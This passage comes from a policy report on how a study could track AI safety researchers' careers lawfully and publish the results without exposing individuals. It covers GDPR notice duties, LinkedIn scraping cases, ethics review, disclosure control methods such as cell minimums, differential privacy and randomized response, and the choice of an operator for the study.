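The EU's GDPR and the UK's version of it can both apply to foreign organizations that monitor people there, so an American nonprofit that follows fellows in London or Berlin will probably have to comply. American privacy law is less comprehensive. Because people in AI safety often move between countries, giving everyone the European protections would be simplest.

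A private nonprofit would normally rely on either consent or legitimate interests. The second requires a genuine purpose, a need for the data, and a judgment that the person's interests don't outweigh that purpose. According to the EDPB, research can qualify whether or not it is commercial, and its benefit to society often carries significant weight in this judgment. A yearly record of someone's employer, role and dates would probably pass. Copying their posts, photograph and list of connections would be hard to justify, because none of this is needed to calculate an exit rate.

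Legitimate interests would be a suitable legal basis for profile checks on people outside the panel, and consent for questionnaires and interviews. But if researchers ask someone's permission for profile checks, they have to accept a refusal rather than carry on under another legal basis, because otherwise the person never had a real choice.

The GDPR's looser rules for research apply only to genuine research. The EDPB's draft gives six signs of it, including a systematic method, ethical standards, independent and qualified researchers, and results that others can check. An AI safety panel with a published protocol could show all six. A fellowship that looks up its alumni only to improve its next funding application is closer to the EDPB's counterexample, a retailer that studies its customers to plan its marketing. The fellowship might still be allowed to look them up, but not under the research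 rules.

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when an organization gets a person's data from another source. *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, the official UK text, requires the organization to tell the person who it is, why it wants the data, on what legal basis, what kinds of data it holds, where the data came from and who will receive them. The Art of Service's *GDPR-Art.14* says this notice is due within a month, or earlier if the organization contacts the person or passes the data on before then.

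The duty to give notice has an exception for cases where notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research. Advisera's *Information to be provided where personal data have not been obtained* reproduces the wording. The exception is unlikely to cover most AI safety researchers. In a field of 3,000 people, many have a work email address on a staff page, and emailing them all would take a few days. The exception is more plausible for someone on a ten-year-old attendance list with no address and a common name, though the study team should still publish the notice on the study's website.

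Article 14 also applies to the two contacts each participant names. Researchers should ask participants to check with their contacts first, and should then send each contact a short notice.

People can also object to the use of their data. The EDPB says organizations may reject an objection when the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest under EU or national law. A nonprofit studying careers should accept every objection, because it would lose little information. Suppose 60 of 3,000 people object and 90 percent of the other 2,940 are still in the field (invented numbers). Retention among all 3,000 is then between 88.2 and 90.2 percent, depending on how many of the 60 stayed. To avoid adding these people again next year, the researchers need to keep a short list of who objected and use it for nothing else.

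### Health, beliefs and coded records

The law protects data about health and beliefs more strictly than other personal data. Burnout is a borderline case, but an answer that mentions depression or a doctor's note clearly contains health data. Coders assigning the career state "on leave" may also learn that someone is on sick leave, but they can avoid recording health data by noting only that the person is on leave. An explanation such as "I left because building these systems is against my religion" reveals a religious belief, and a principled objection to AI development might also count as a protected belief.

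Unless a national or EU law authorizes the research, studies usually rely on explicit consent, a clear statement that the person agrees to this particular use. The EDPB also allows the use of sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves, for example on social media. This may cover a researcher's post about their own breakdown, but not a former colleague's remark about it.

Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for all research data. The EDPB wants researchers to use anonymous data if possible, coded data if not, and names only where strictly necessary. In a career panel, the people who look up profiles need names, but the statisticians who calculate exit rates do not. The EDPB also suggests safeguards such as confidentiality agreements and independent ethical oversight. Before starting, the researchers should also write down what could go wrong for participants and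 how they will prevent it, an assessment the GDPR requires for high-risk projects.

A coded file may still be personal data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's highest court held that coded data might not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone, but that the original collector still has to inform people (*Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR*, National Law Review, 2026). In AI safety, many recipients could identify someone. An analyst who knows the field might need only the entry "left a four-person interpretability team in March 2026" to work out the name.

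### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR without replacing it. According to the official notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), research now counts as scientific if it can reasonably be described that way, whether it is publicly or privately funded. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* that people can give broad consent to an area of research.

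The Act also exempts organizations from notifying people about some reuses of data collected directly from them. A program that wants to study its 2022 application forms need not notify every applicant if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. *Chapter III Rights of the data subject* lists some factors for judging whether the effort is disproportionate, including the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. The program must use the data only for research or similar purposes and take steps to protect people, including publishing the information it would otherwise have sent them. A program that can still email its alumni would have a weak case for the exemption. The regulator issued draft guidance on these rules in February 2026, and Stephenson Harwood's *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework for life sciences* (2026) still described it as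 a draft in July.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the EU has not yet changed the rules. William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* notes that the proposal would give the GDPR its first express definition of scientific research. The Commission also proposed specifying that information is not personal data for an organization that can't identify the person it describes. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this would narrow the law's protection.

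The member states agreed on their own version in the Council on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. This version keeps the existing definition of personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council's version adds an article on when coded data are personal and lightens the duty to inform people in low-risk situations. It would also exempt research from some obligations. None of this is law, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts a position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), dated November 24. A panel that enrolls people before then should follow the current rules, which are unlikely to be less strict than the new ones.

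### Copying profiles from LinkedIn

Collecting profiles by software, known as scraping, raises three separate legal questions:

| Area of law | Main question | Safer practice |
|---|---|---|
| Computer access | Did the researchers get past a login or a technical block without permission? | Never use fake accounts |
| Contract | Did they accept terms that forbid copying? | Read the terms, or ask participants to send a CV |
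| Privacy | Do they have a legal basis, and have they told people? | Collect little and send notices |

A study can pass one of these tests and fail another, as happened to hiQ Labs, a company that used public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which staff were most likely to be recruited away. LinkedIn tried to block it, but hiQ won a court order in 2017 that let it continue, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision in 2021. In April 2022 the appeals court reached the same result again, reasoning that reading public pages probably did not break the federal law against unauthorized computer access.

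Scrapers often cite that ruling, but hiQ lost in the end. The lower court dissolved the order in August 2022, according to Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*. National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment* reports that in November the court held that LinkedIn could enforce its ban on scraping and fake profiles as a contract. The companies settled in December. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and agreed to stop scraping and delete its data, source code and algorithms, according to ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022). Privacy World adds that hiQ agreed LinkedIn could establish a violation of computer-access law, partly because of fake accounts that reached password-protected pages. The judgment sets no precedent because the parties agreed to it.

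Later cases against data sellers also depended on how the sellers got the data. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. A year later, LinkedIn sued Proxycurl, a seller of profile data, accusing it of using fake accounts. Proxycurl shut down in July 2025. A career study that buys profiles from such a company could lose its source between waves, and it would still have to notify the people in the data.

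The French regulator, the CNIL, fined KASPR €240,000. KASPR's browser extension gave customers the contact details of people on LinkedIn, and its database held about 160 million contacts (CNIL, *Data scraping*, 2024). KASPR had collected details that users had chosen to show only to their connections and their connections' connections. The CNIL ruled that collecting these details was unlawful because people on a professional network would not reasonably expect it.

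The CNIL treated it as lawful for KASPR to collect details that users had left visible to everyone, but faulted how the company handled them. KASPR kept each record for five years from its latest update, usually a job change. People who changed jobs often might therefore never drop out of the database. A career panel could easily make the same mistake, because it also updates its records whenever someone changes jobs. The panel should set an end date for each record at enrollment and extend it only for a stated research reason.

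KASPR also waited four years to inform people and then wrote to them only in English. When they asked where their details came from, it answered only that the sources were public. Researchers in an AI safety study can answer that question properly if they record the source and date of every entry. When the regulator closed the case in March 2026, CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026) reported that the company had deleted its database and stopped collecting data from LinkedIn.

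Researchers tracking a few hundred alumni can avoid most of these problems by reading each profile in a browser and typing the employer, job title and dates into a form. Saving complete copies of profiles, or running a script while logged in, is riskier because LinkedIn's terms restrict copying. Participants who agree to profile checks can also download their own profile and send it to the researchers.

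### When a study needs ethics review

A study that has a legal basis for collecting data may also need ethical approval. In the United States, the Common Rule, a federal regulation, requires ethics review of most research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply similar standards to all their research on people. A nonprofit that pays for its own survey usually has no legal duty to get a review, but a university partner or journal may require one.

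The Common Rule exempts many surveys from full review, but a panel that stores names next to answers about burnout would normally need at least a limited review. Research that uses only public profiles often falls outside the rule, because the rule covers research that involves interacting with people or using identifiable private information. In the UK, no general law requires ethics review of social surveys, but universities and many funders require it. EU countries have their own rules, and under the EDPB's draft, an ethics review helps show that a project is genuine research.

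A nonprofit without a review board has three options. It can run the study with a university and submit it to the university's ethics board, as an AI start-up does in an EDPB example about research on bias in AI models. It can pay an independent board to review the study. Or it can set up its own panel with, say, a research ethicist, a privacy lawyer and someone who has left AI safety, none of whom depends on the study's funders. The third option is the cheapest, but a journal that requires approval from a recognized board may not accept the panel's approval. The review has to come before enrollment, because boards generally don't approve research after the fact.

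### Someone who declined but has a public profile

Tomas, a hypothetical policy researcher, never attended a training program. The study's researchers found him on a think tank's staff page and invited him to take a survey, and he replied "No, thanks." His public LinkedIn page shows that he moved to a consulting firm in March 2026. The researchers have to decide whether to record the move.

One argument for recording it is that Tomas published it himself, for an audience that includes strangers. The study will report only totals and would require nothing from him. Leaving out everyone like him could also distort the result. Suppose that 100 people leave a field of 1,000, and that 80 percent of those who stay agree to take part but only half of those who leave do. A study limited to people who consented would count 50 exits among 770 people, an exit rate of 6.5 percent instead of 10. Funders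 might then conclude that the field has no retention problem.

But the study would hold information that Tomas never published. His profile gives two jobs and a date. The study's file would add the label "left AI safety", which he might dispute, and next year's check would show whether he had deleted anything. Similar files on 3,000 people would let someone list everyone who had left a particular employer or had a gap of eight months between jobs. A recruiter or a hostile journalist could probably find each fact separately, but few would do the work for the whole field. Tomas would bear the consequences of a leak without having agreed to the risk.

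Both arguments have merit, and the reply is most convincing as a case against keeping detailed records. If the study keeps only the employer, career state and dates, and stores them separately from names, a leak would do less harm and the estimate would be almost as good. Using Tomas's posts to guess why he left would add much more risk, and the guess might be wrong.

Tomas's "No, thanks" may have meant only that he had no time for a questionnaire, but the researchers shouldn't choose the interpretation that suits them. They should write once more, explain that they plan to check his public profile once a year for his employer and dates, and include a link to opt out. This message can also serve as the notice that Article 14 of the GDPR requires. If he uses the link, they delete his record and count his career state as unknown. If he doesn't reply, they can record his move to the consulting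 firm.

If Tomas had received the enrollment form and left the box for profile checks blank, he would already have refused. The researchers would not need to send him a second message, and they should leave his profile alone.

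## Publishing results without exposing individuals

The study will publish individual job moves only as part of totals, but in a small field a total can describe a single person. Removing names helps keep strangers from identifying people, but colleagues often already know that someone has left and can learn why from a table of results.

### A table without names

Suppose that Dana, the invented researcher who went to a bank, worked in London, and that her panel covers 40 alumni. Its organizers publish this table, which is also invented:

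| Program year, role and city | Alumni | Left the field | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, research, San Francisco | 11 | 3 | Burnout (3) |
| 2022, research, London | 5 | 1 | Management (1) |
| 2022, governance, London | 4 | 0 | |
| 2023, research, San Francisco | 10 | 4 | Pay (2), end of funding (2) |
| 2023, research, London | 6 | 0 | |
| 2023, governance, London | 4 | 0 | |

Dana's former colleagues know when she did the program, what she worked on and where, and that she now works at a bank. They can therefore tell that the one departure in the second row is hers and that she left because of her manager. She had kept this reason out of her first exit interview because she needed a reference. Her manager can read the table too.

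In its guidance on publishing tables, the UK's Government Analysis Function warns about groups whose members are likely to be aware of each other. It also notes that when a dataset covers most of the eligible people, a reader can assume that a particular person is in it. A study that tries to count the whole AI safety workforce gets better estimates than a small sample, but its participants are no longer protected by readers' uncertainty about who took part.

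Interview transcripts are even harder to make anonymous. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined transcripts Anthropic had published of its interviews with scientists, after removing some details. Twenty-four of the interviews mentioned published work, and an AI model with web search linked six of these to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

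Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in the dataset and found 43 matches. They had no list of true identities to check these against, so they also generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. They masked the names in a sample of interviews whose subjects AI models had already identified, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of them. These people had all described themselves online, as many AI safety researchers do. A career study should keep its transcripts private and publish only short paraphrases that the interviewee has approved. Even a detail like "my project changed three times in a year" could let Dana's old team recognize her.

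### How many people a cell needs

The simplest protection is to require a minimum number of people in each cell of a table. A cell of one describes a single person, and in a cell of two, each person can subtract their own answer to learn the other's. With three, nobody can do this alone, which is why Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, considers three the only minimum with a logical basis. Ten is more popular, but he found no statistical argument for it and thinks organizations mostly copy it from one another.

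A minimum group size of three is too low for AI safety because people may share what they know. Two of three leavers might be housemates, who could combine what they know to learn about the third. Employee surveys tend to set higher minimums. OPM (2022), the US government's personnel office, reports survey results for an agency or one of its units only if at least ten people responded. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that surveys federal employees, doesn't share results for demographic groups of fewer than 30.

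A reasonable rule for AI safety would be to publish a group's exit rate only if the group has at least ten people, to publish reasons for leaving only if at least ten people left, and to leave out table cells that count only one or two people. Dana's program could then report that eight of its 40 alumni had left, but it would have to combine their reasons with those from other programs. If 5 percent of a field of 3,000 left in a year, there would be 150 leavers, enough to compare reasons between nonprofits and companies but rarely between individual employers.

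Hiding a small cell doesn't work if readers can calculate its value from the rest of the table. If a table shows 12 leavers, of whom six cited pay and five the end of funding, the hidden number for burnout must be one. Researchers then have to hide a second cell or remove the total. OPM hides all the results for a demographic question if exactly one answer has fewer than four responses. Hiding extra cells can leave little to publish. In one example from the Government Analysis Function, protecting a table of benefit claims meant hiding nine of its 12 cells. Merging categories often preserves more information than hiding cells.

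### When everyone gives the same reason

Researchers who share individual records instead of totals often use k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same identifying details as at least k − 1 others. In the example, these details are program year, role and city. The smallest row has four alumni, so the underlying records are 4-anonymous. But 4-anonymity doesn't protect Dana, because readers can also see who has left the field. If leaving counts as an identifying detail, no other record matches hers.

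The first row shows a different weakness. Three people left, so none of them stands out, but all three left because of burnout. Anyone who knows that a particular person is among them learns something about that person's health. *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues) calls this a homogeneity attack. In its example, a hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table that includes a woman's neighbor, whose age and zip code she knows. Four records match him, and all four patients have cancer, so she learns that he has cancer.

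A larger k makes it less common for everyone in a group to share the same sensitive answer, but doesn't rule it out. *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) points out that k-anonymity doesn't limit how many people in a group share that answer. If three reasons for leaving are equally common and people's reasons are unrelated, everyone gives the same reason in one in nine groups of three and one in 81 groups of five. In AI safety, reasons within a group are often related, since a whole team may burn out under the same deadline or lose the same grant.

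Machanavajjhala and colleagues propose ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least ℓ well-represented answers to the sensitive question. Merging the first two rows of Dana's table would give four leavers, three citing burnout and one citing management. Outsiders could no longer be sure of anyone's reason, but Dana, who cited management, could work out that the other three had all cited burnout. Researchers should therefore check that each group would still contain different answers if any one member were removed.

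### Comparing two reports

Tables that are safe separately can expose someone together, which statisticians call differencing. Here are two invented reports on the same panel:

| Main reason | October 2027 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| End of funding | 5 | 5 |
| Burnout | 4 | 5 |
| Management | 3 | 3 |
| Total leavers | 12 | 13 |

Ravi, a member of the panel, announced publicly in January 2027 that he was leaving AI safety. Under the study's twelve-month rule, he would enter the count in January 2028. If readers know of no other departure at that time, they can conclude that he left because of burnout, even though every number in both tables is at least three.

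A higher minimum cell size may not solve this. In Ritchie's example, one table covers 150 residents and another covers the 143 who own their homes. The smallest number in either table is 11, but subtracting one table from the other reveals several people who are each the only non-owner in their age group and area. A minimum cell size would have to be 35 to prevent this on its own. Ritchie also shows that this kind of subtraction, called differencing, has no complete solution, because researchers would need to know every table that anyone will ever produce from the same data.

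The researchers can still make it much harder. The study could publish reasons once a year, for that year's leavers only, and never revise the table afterwards. Profile searches keep finding late exits, and if the researchers found one more 2027 exit and reissued that year's reasons, readers could subtract the old table from the new one and learn that person's reason, as in Ravi's case. The researchers can correct the total without changing the reasons table. They should also compare each new table with figures from other publishers, since a fellowship's own report might let readers subtract its alumni from the total for all programs.

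### Adding noise to a count

ONS, the UK's national statistics office, generally recommends making small random changes to counts, partly because readers who subtract one table from another can't trust the result. Differential privacy turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. It compares two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person and the other doesn't. For every possible published result, and whichever dataset comes first:

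probability of the result with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability of the result with the other

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most one. To satisfy the rule, researchers can therefore add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large errors increasingly unlikely:

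published count = true count + Laplace noise of scale 1/ε

standard deviation of the noise = √2 / ε

Suppose that six of 129 people have left, as in the 2021 check of conference attendees, so the true exit rate is 4.7 percent:

| ε | Standard deviation | As a share of 129 people | Range of 95 percent of published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 people | 1.1 percentage points | 3 to 9 |
| 0.1 | 14 people | 11 percentage points | −24 to 36 |

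With ε = 1, readers can still see that few people left. A reader who initially put the chance that a particular person left at 50 percent could raise it to at most 73 percent. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52 percent, but the published count is useless and may be negative.

Each release weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the researchers publish a yearly count of how many of the same 129 people are out of the field, with ε = 1 each time, the total after six years is 6. The guarantee then allows a reader to go from 50 percent to 99.8 percent sure. To keep the total at 1, the researchers would have to use an ε of 1/6 for each release, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 8.5 people, more than the number who left. Readers can also average out the noise. If researchers published the same count 100 times with new noise, the average would typically be within a fraction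 of a person of the true number.

Differential privacy could work for field-wide totals, since an error of 8.5 people in a field of 3,000 is only 0.3 percentage points. It is poorly suited to single programs because noise has a bigger effect on small groups, as slides on NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* note. Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) notes that most research on the method assumes a single, unchanging database, whereas a panel gains members and new answers every year. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) concluded that strict differential privacy would be severely constrained even for the 2021 EU census, and favored noise with a fixed maximum. For most AI safety studies, a few annual tables about large groups would be simpler and more useful.

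### Hiding an answer from the researchers

None of these methods helps someone who doesn't trust the researchers. A worker who plans to leave, for example, may not want anyone to have a record of it. One solution is randomized response, which the statistician Warner proposed in 1965 (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015, *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*). In a simple version, the respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

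Half the respondents answer truthfully, and a quarter say "yes" because of the second flip, so:

share who say yes = 0.5 × true share + 0.25

true share = 2 × share who say yes − 0.5

If 35 of 100 people say "yes", an estimated 20 percent plan to leave. Any one "yes" could come from the coin, but it still raises the estimated chance that the person plans to leave from 20 to 43 percent.

Doubling the share who say yes also doubles its random error. If half of 100 respondents plan to leave, the standard error is 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for a direct question. The loss of precision is greater for rarer answers. If 20 percent plan to leave, the standard error rises from 4 points to 9.5, so the study would need nearly six times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct question.

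People also have to follow the instructions. In the example, about 25 people have to say "yes" because of the coin flip. If five of them refuse because it looks like an admission, the estimate falls from 20 to 10 percent. The method also doesn't help much in testing whether people who plan to leave actually do, because researchers don't know who those people are. Blair and colleagues found surprisingly few practical applications. For an AI safety panel, it would make more sense to ask about plans directly and protect the answers, and to keep the coin for one-off surveys in which people might otherwise lie. People should flip a real coin, since a website could record the result.

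### Storing the data and deciding who sees it

Careful tables are little help if someone leaks the file behind them. The study can limit the damage by dividing the data, with random ID numbers as the only link:

| File | Contents | Who can open it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Names, addresses, ID numbers | Two people who send questionnaires and look up careers | Six months after the last wave |
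| Careers and answers | ID numbers, career states, dates, survey answers | Statisticians | Remove employers and exact dates six months after the last wave |
| Interview recordings | Audio | The interviewer | After checking the transcript |
| Interview transcripts | Text without names | Two coders | One year after coding |

The deletion dates must also apply to backups. A sequence of three employers can identify someone even if their name is removed, so the researchers should use broad employer types and years in the second file instead of employer names and exact dates.

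Two programs can find the people who appear on both their lists by matching protected email addresses, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did. One common method is a hash, a function that turns each address into a code that nobody can directly reverse. But someone who obtained the codes could run every known address in the field through the same function and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the function prevents this as long as the key stays secret, so a third party should hold the key and do the matching. The codes won't match if someone gives one program a work address and the other a personal one, so the third party would also have to compare names.

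Outside researchers may have good reasons to want the data. Christopher Clay shares his dataset of fellows only with people who apply, and asks applicants without ties to a major AI safety organization to explain what they want it for. But insiders are the most likely to recognize someone in the data, and may have managed them, so every applicant should have to explain their purpose and promise not to identify anyone. It would be safer still for the study team to run applicants' analyses for them and check the results before releasing them. The UK Department for Education's *Statistical disclosure control policy for DfE data* describes a similar check at ONS's secure research service, where every output must meet a minimum count of ten by default.

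Employers may ask for their own staff's answers, especially if they helped to recruit respondents. The researchers should agree with them in writing beforehand that they will get only tables that meet the same rules as published ones, even if they contribute money.

A promise of confidentiality doesn't override a court order. If an AI company sued a former employee, its lawyers might seek the recording of the interview in which she explained why she left. Some American studies can get a federal Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects identifiable research data against subpoenas, but these are mainly for health research and a career study may not qualify. The most dependable protection is to delete recordings on schedule, before any legal demand arrives, because deleting them afterwards could be illegal. The researchers should choose a lawyer in advance and, where the law allows, warn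 the participant before handing anything over.

### Before each release

Someone who did not produce the tables should go through this list:

1. Check that every group has at least ten people and every table of reasons at least ten leavers.
2. Look for cells of one or two, including any that readers could calculate from the totals.
3. Check that no group would have a single shared answer if one member were removed.
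4. Treat everything visible on a public profile as an identifying detail, including the fact that someone has left.
5. Subtract the new figures from all earlier releases and from figures that programs and employers have published.
6. If the figures contain noise, add the new ε to the running total and stop at the limit set when the study began.
7. Remove direct quotations, and confirm that interviewees have approved any paraphrase of what they said.
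8. Give the draft to a trusted person who knows the field well, and ask them to spend an hour trying to identify people. If they succeed, merge groups or cut the table.
9. Save a copy of the final tables in a release log for the next comparison.

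## Who could run the tracking, and what it would cost

Whoever runs the study will hold files on thousands of people for years, and will sometimes have to publish figures that embarrass a program or an employer. A suitable operator needs:

1. Access to people across the whole field, including those at AI companies and universities.
2. Nothing to gain or lose from a high exit rate.
3. The trust of workers, including those who are thinking of leaving.
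4. Experience of running surveys, preferably panels.
5. The legal capacity to hold personal data and answer people who ask about it.
6. Funding for at least three waves.

The twelve-month rule requires at least three waves. If the first wave is in October 2027, the researchers can't confirm the exit rate for the following year until the October 2029 wave.

### The candidates

Training programs have the best lists of people to track, but they also have a stake in the results. Kidd quoted the 80 percent figure for MATS alumni in a fundraising post, and MATS uses it to recruit fellows. If it fell to 60 percent, MATS would have to explain the drop to applicants and donors. MATS is open about some of the weaknesses in its data, and describes its 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 responses, as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. Even so, its table shows 83 to 100 percent of every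 cohort at AI safety organizations, while the summary underneath gives 50 to 80 percent or more. An outside reviewer would probably have asked about the discrepancy.

Alumni may also hesitate to tell BlueDot Impact about their doubts, because it now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to move into the field, and they may want one later.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no ties to the programs, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. LASR Labs' claim that 90 percent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that AI Safety Camp did this because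 its fundraising had gone badly, and that better-funded programs had little reason to do the same.

80,000 Hours knows people from many programs. Its headhunters search a database of more than 16,000 candidates and ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter, according to its August 2026 job advert, *Talent Database Lead*. But about half of the people who got those jobs were never in the database. Candidates also want 80,000 Hours to recommend them, which gives them a reason to hide any plans to leave.

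Kairos is building something closer to a shared list. Its Talent Commons is a database in which programs share information about consenting participants and applicants. Kairos is piloting it with several organizations and hopes it will later help track the effects of training programs. People can see everything in their profile and opt out at any time. Kairos also wants the software to log who views which information, according to another job advert, Kairos' *Contract Software Engineer*. These are good protections, but the database exists to help employers find candidates, and people who have left the field have little reason to keep their profiles. Kairos also runs its own training programs, with $50 million from Coefficient Giving.

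Coefficient Giving could easily pay for the study. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that it gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. It also surveyed people about their careers in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60 percent of the 329 respondents in 2023 listed a program or organization funded by Coefficient Giving's team among the four main influences on their careers. But the surveys went to people who were doing relevant work or seemed likely to, so they could not show how many had left the field. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has also investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results.

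Rethink Priorities has survey skills from years of running the EA Survey, but that survey has not followed the same people for long. Rethink Priorities is also close to the community it studies and has received grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). CSET started with Open Philanthropy money too. Its PATHWISE tool tracks American AI talent, and its classifier for AI development jobs could be a useful model. However, *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates the size of the workforce by multiplying the share of relevant job postings in each occupation by the number of people employed in it, which gives a total but does not follow individuals between jobs.

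Government statistics offices have strong legal protection for their data, decades of experience with panel surveys and no stake in the result, but their samples would include few AI safety workers. If 500 Americans with doctorates worked in AI safety (an invented number), a survey of one in ten doctorate holders would reach about 50 of them. The office would also struggle to identify them because, as Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita point out, standard occupation categories miss new technical roles.

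Independent researchers can work quickly. Christopher Clay put together *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* during a summer project, and no organization has published anything larger. But one person can't promise to be available in 2029, and may by then work for one of the programs being tracked.

| Operator | In its favor | Against it | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training programs | Complete lists of their own participants | Use the results to recruit and raise money | Supply lists |
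| 80,000 Hours | Contacts in many parts of the field | Recommends the same people for jobs | Help find missing people |
| Kairos | Consent and shared records across programs | Runs programs, and loses touch with leavers | Help match records |
| Coefficient Giving | Money and influence over grantees | Funds many of the people under study | Pay, and require lists |
| Rethink Priorities | Survey skill | Close to the community and its funders | Advise on questions |
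| CSET | Experience of classifying AI jobs | Covers only the US and counts jobs, not careers | Advise on coding |
| Statistics offices | Legal protection and no stake | Too few AI safety workers in their samples | Provide tested methods |
| Independent researchers | Fast and cheap | May not last three waves | Run pilots and check results |
| University survey centers | Panels, lawyers and ethics boards | Slow, and new to AI safety | Hold the data and run the study |

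A university survey center is the best choice to run the study, though it has no lists of its own. NORC at the University of Chicago, for example, conducts the NLSY97 interviews. Coders with a good written guide can tell whether someone still has a safety job. Judging a program's effect on AI risk is harder because it takes detailed knowledge of the research, so Kidd reasonably doubts that independent evaluators are necessarily better at it than Coefficient Giving.

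### What universities promised and published

Universities also have a stake in their graduates' careers, but for a long time few tracked what happened to their postdocs. *Tracking Career Outcomes for Postdoctoral Scholars* concludes that calls for better tracking in three major reports over 20 years had "largely gone unheeded".

In December 2017, nine American universities and a cancer institute founded the Coalition for Next Generation Life Science. They promised to publish figures on admissions, time to complete a doctorate, demographics, the length of postdoctoral training, and the jobs of former students and postdocs (Weiler, 2017, *University Coalition Seeks to Improve Transparency on Career Prospects, Opportunities*). They would start in February 2018 and add the rest over 18 months.

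The first figures came out on time, on February 1. They covered admissions, enrollment and completion, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Coalition studies where science PhDs find work* (2018). These were easy to provide because universities already have them on file. The coalition had 51 members by October 2019, as Virginia Tech (2019) reported when it joined. Some members now publish detailed career data. Weill Cornell reports what its graduates are doing just after the degree and five, ten and 15 years later, and UMBC has a career outcomes dashboard whose data anyone can download.

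The members started with an imperfect system, and they had outside money from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and an anonymous donor. They also had less to fear from publishing bad news than AI safety programs do. Their founding article stated that only about 10 percent of US biomedical scientists get a tenure-track post within five years of their PhD, and the coalition's purpose was to tell students so. An AI safety program that publishes a low figure may lose applicants to one that publishes nothing.

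The coalition's approach would not be enough to measure turnover. Members post results on their own websites, so a reader can't follow someone who trained at two members. Mathur and colleagues expected shared career categories to make a central repository more powerful. AI safety needs such a repository more than universities do because so many fellows go through several programs. Snapshots five years apart also miss anyone who leaves and returns in between.

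### Making reports a condition of funding

A funder could get data sooner than a voluntary coalition. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, Constellation and Kairos, so a tracking requirement in its grant agreements would cover a large part of the training system. The University of California, San Francisco, had to follow its postdocs for ten years under a similar requirement in a federal training grant. Some of the data already exist. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, had used its impact assessment only in a funding application, but published it after reading Thomas-Walters's audit.

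Coefficient Giving wrote in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) that applicants monitored their results in very different ways, and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards. Open Philanthropy had written almost the same sentence after an earlier call for proposals from groups that promote effective giving. One of the 2026 grants, to a fellowship that places economists in governments, pays for measuring the fellowship's long-term effect on careers.

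The main objection to a funder running the tracking is that people will not tell a funder they may leave. A researcher whose grant ends in June has good reason to seem committed in April, and a manager may worry that a high exit rate will cost the organization its next grant. Promising confidentiality helps only if people believe the promise, and some won't in a field that depends so heavily on one funder. Grantees might also become selective about whom they count as a participant.

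The objection is a convincing reason not to require reports on individuals, but it is not a convincing reason to reject every requirement. A funder could require each program to give its complete admissions lists to an outside body and to invite its participants to join the panel. The funder would learn only whether the program had done so. Nobody would have to answer a questionnaire to keep a grant, and privacy law would still apply to the lists. This requirement would not cover the safety teams at AI companies, whose participation would be voluntary.

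### Dividing the work

Under this arrangement, no single organization has both the names and an interest in the result:

1. Several funders pay a university survey center for three waves in advance, so that none of them can threaten to withdraw after a bad first year.
2. The center publishes its definitions and planned analysis before it sees any data.
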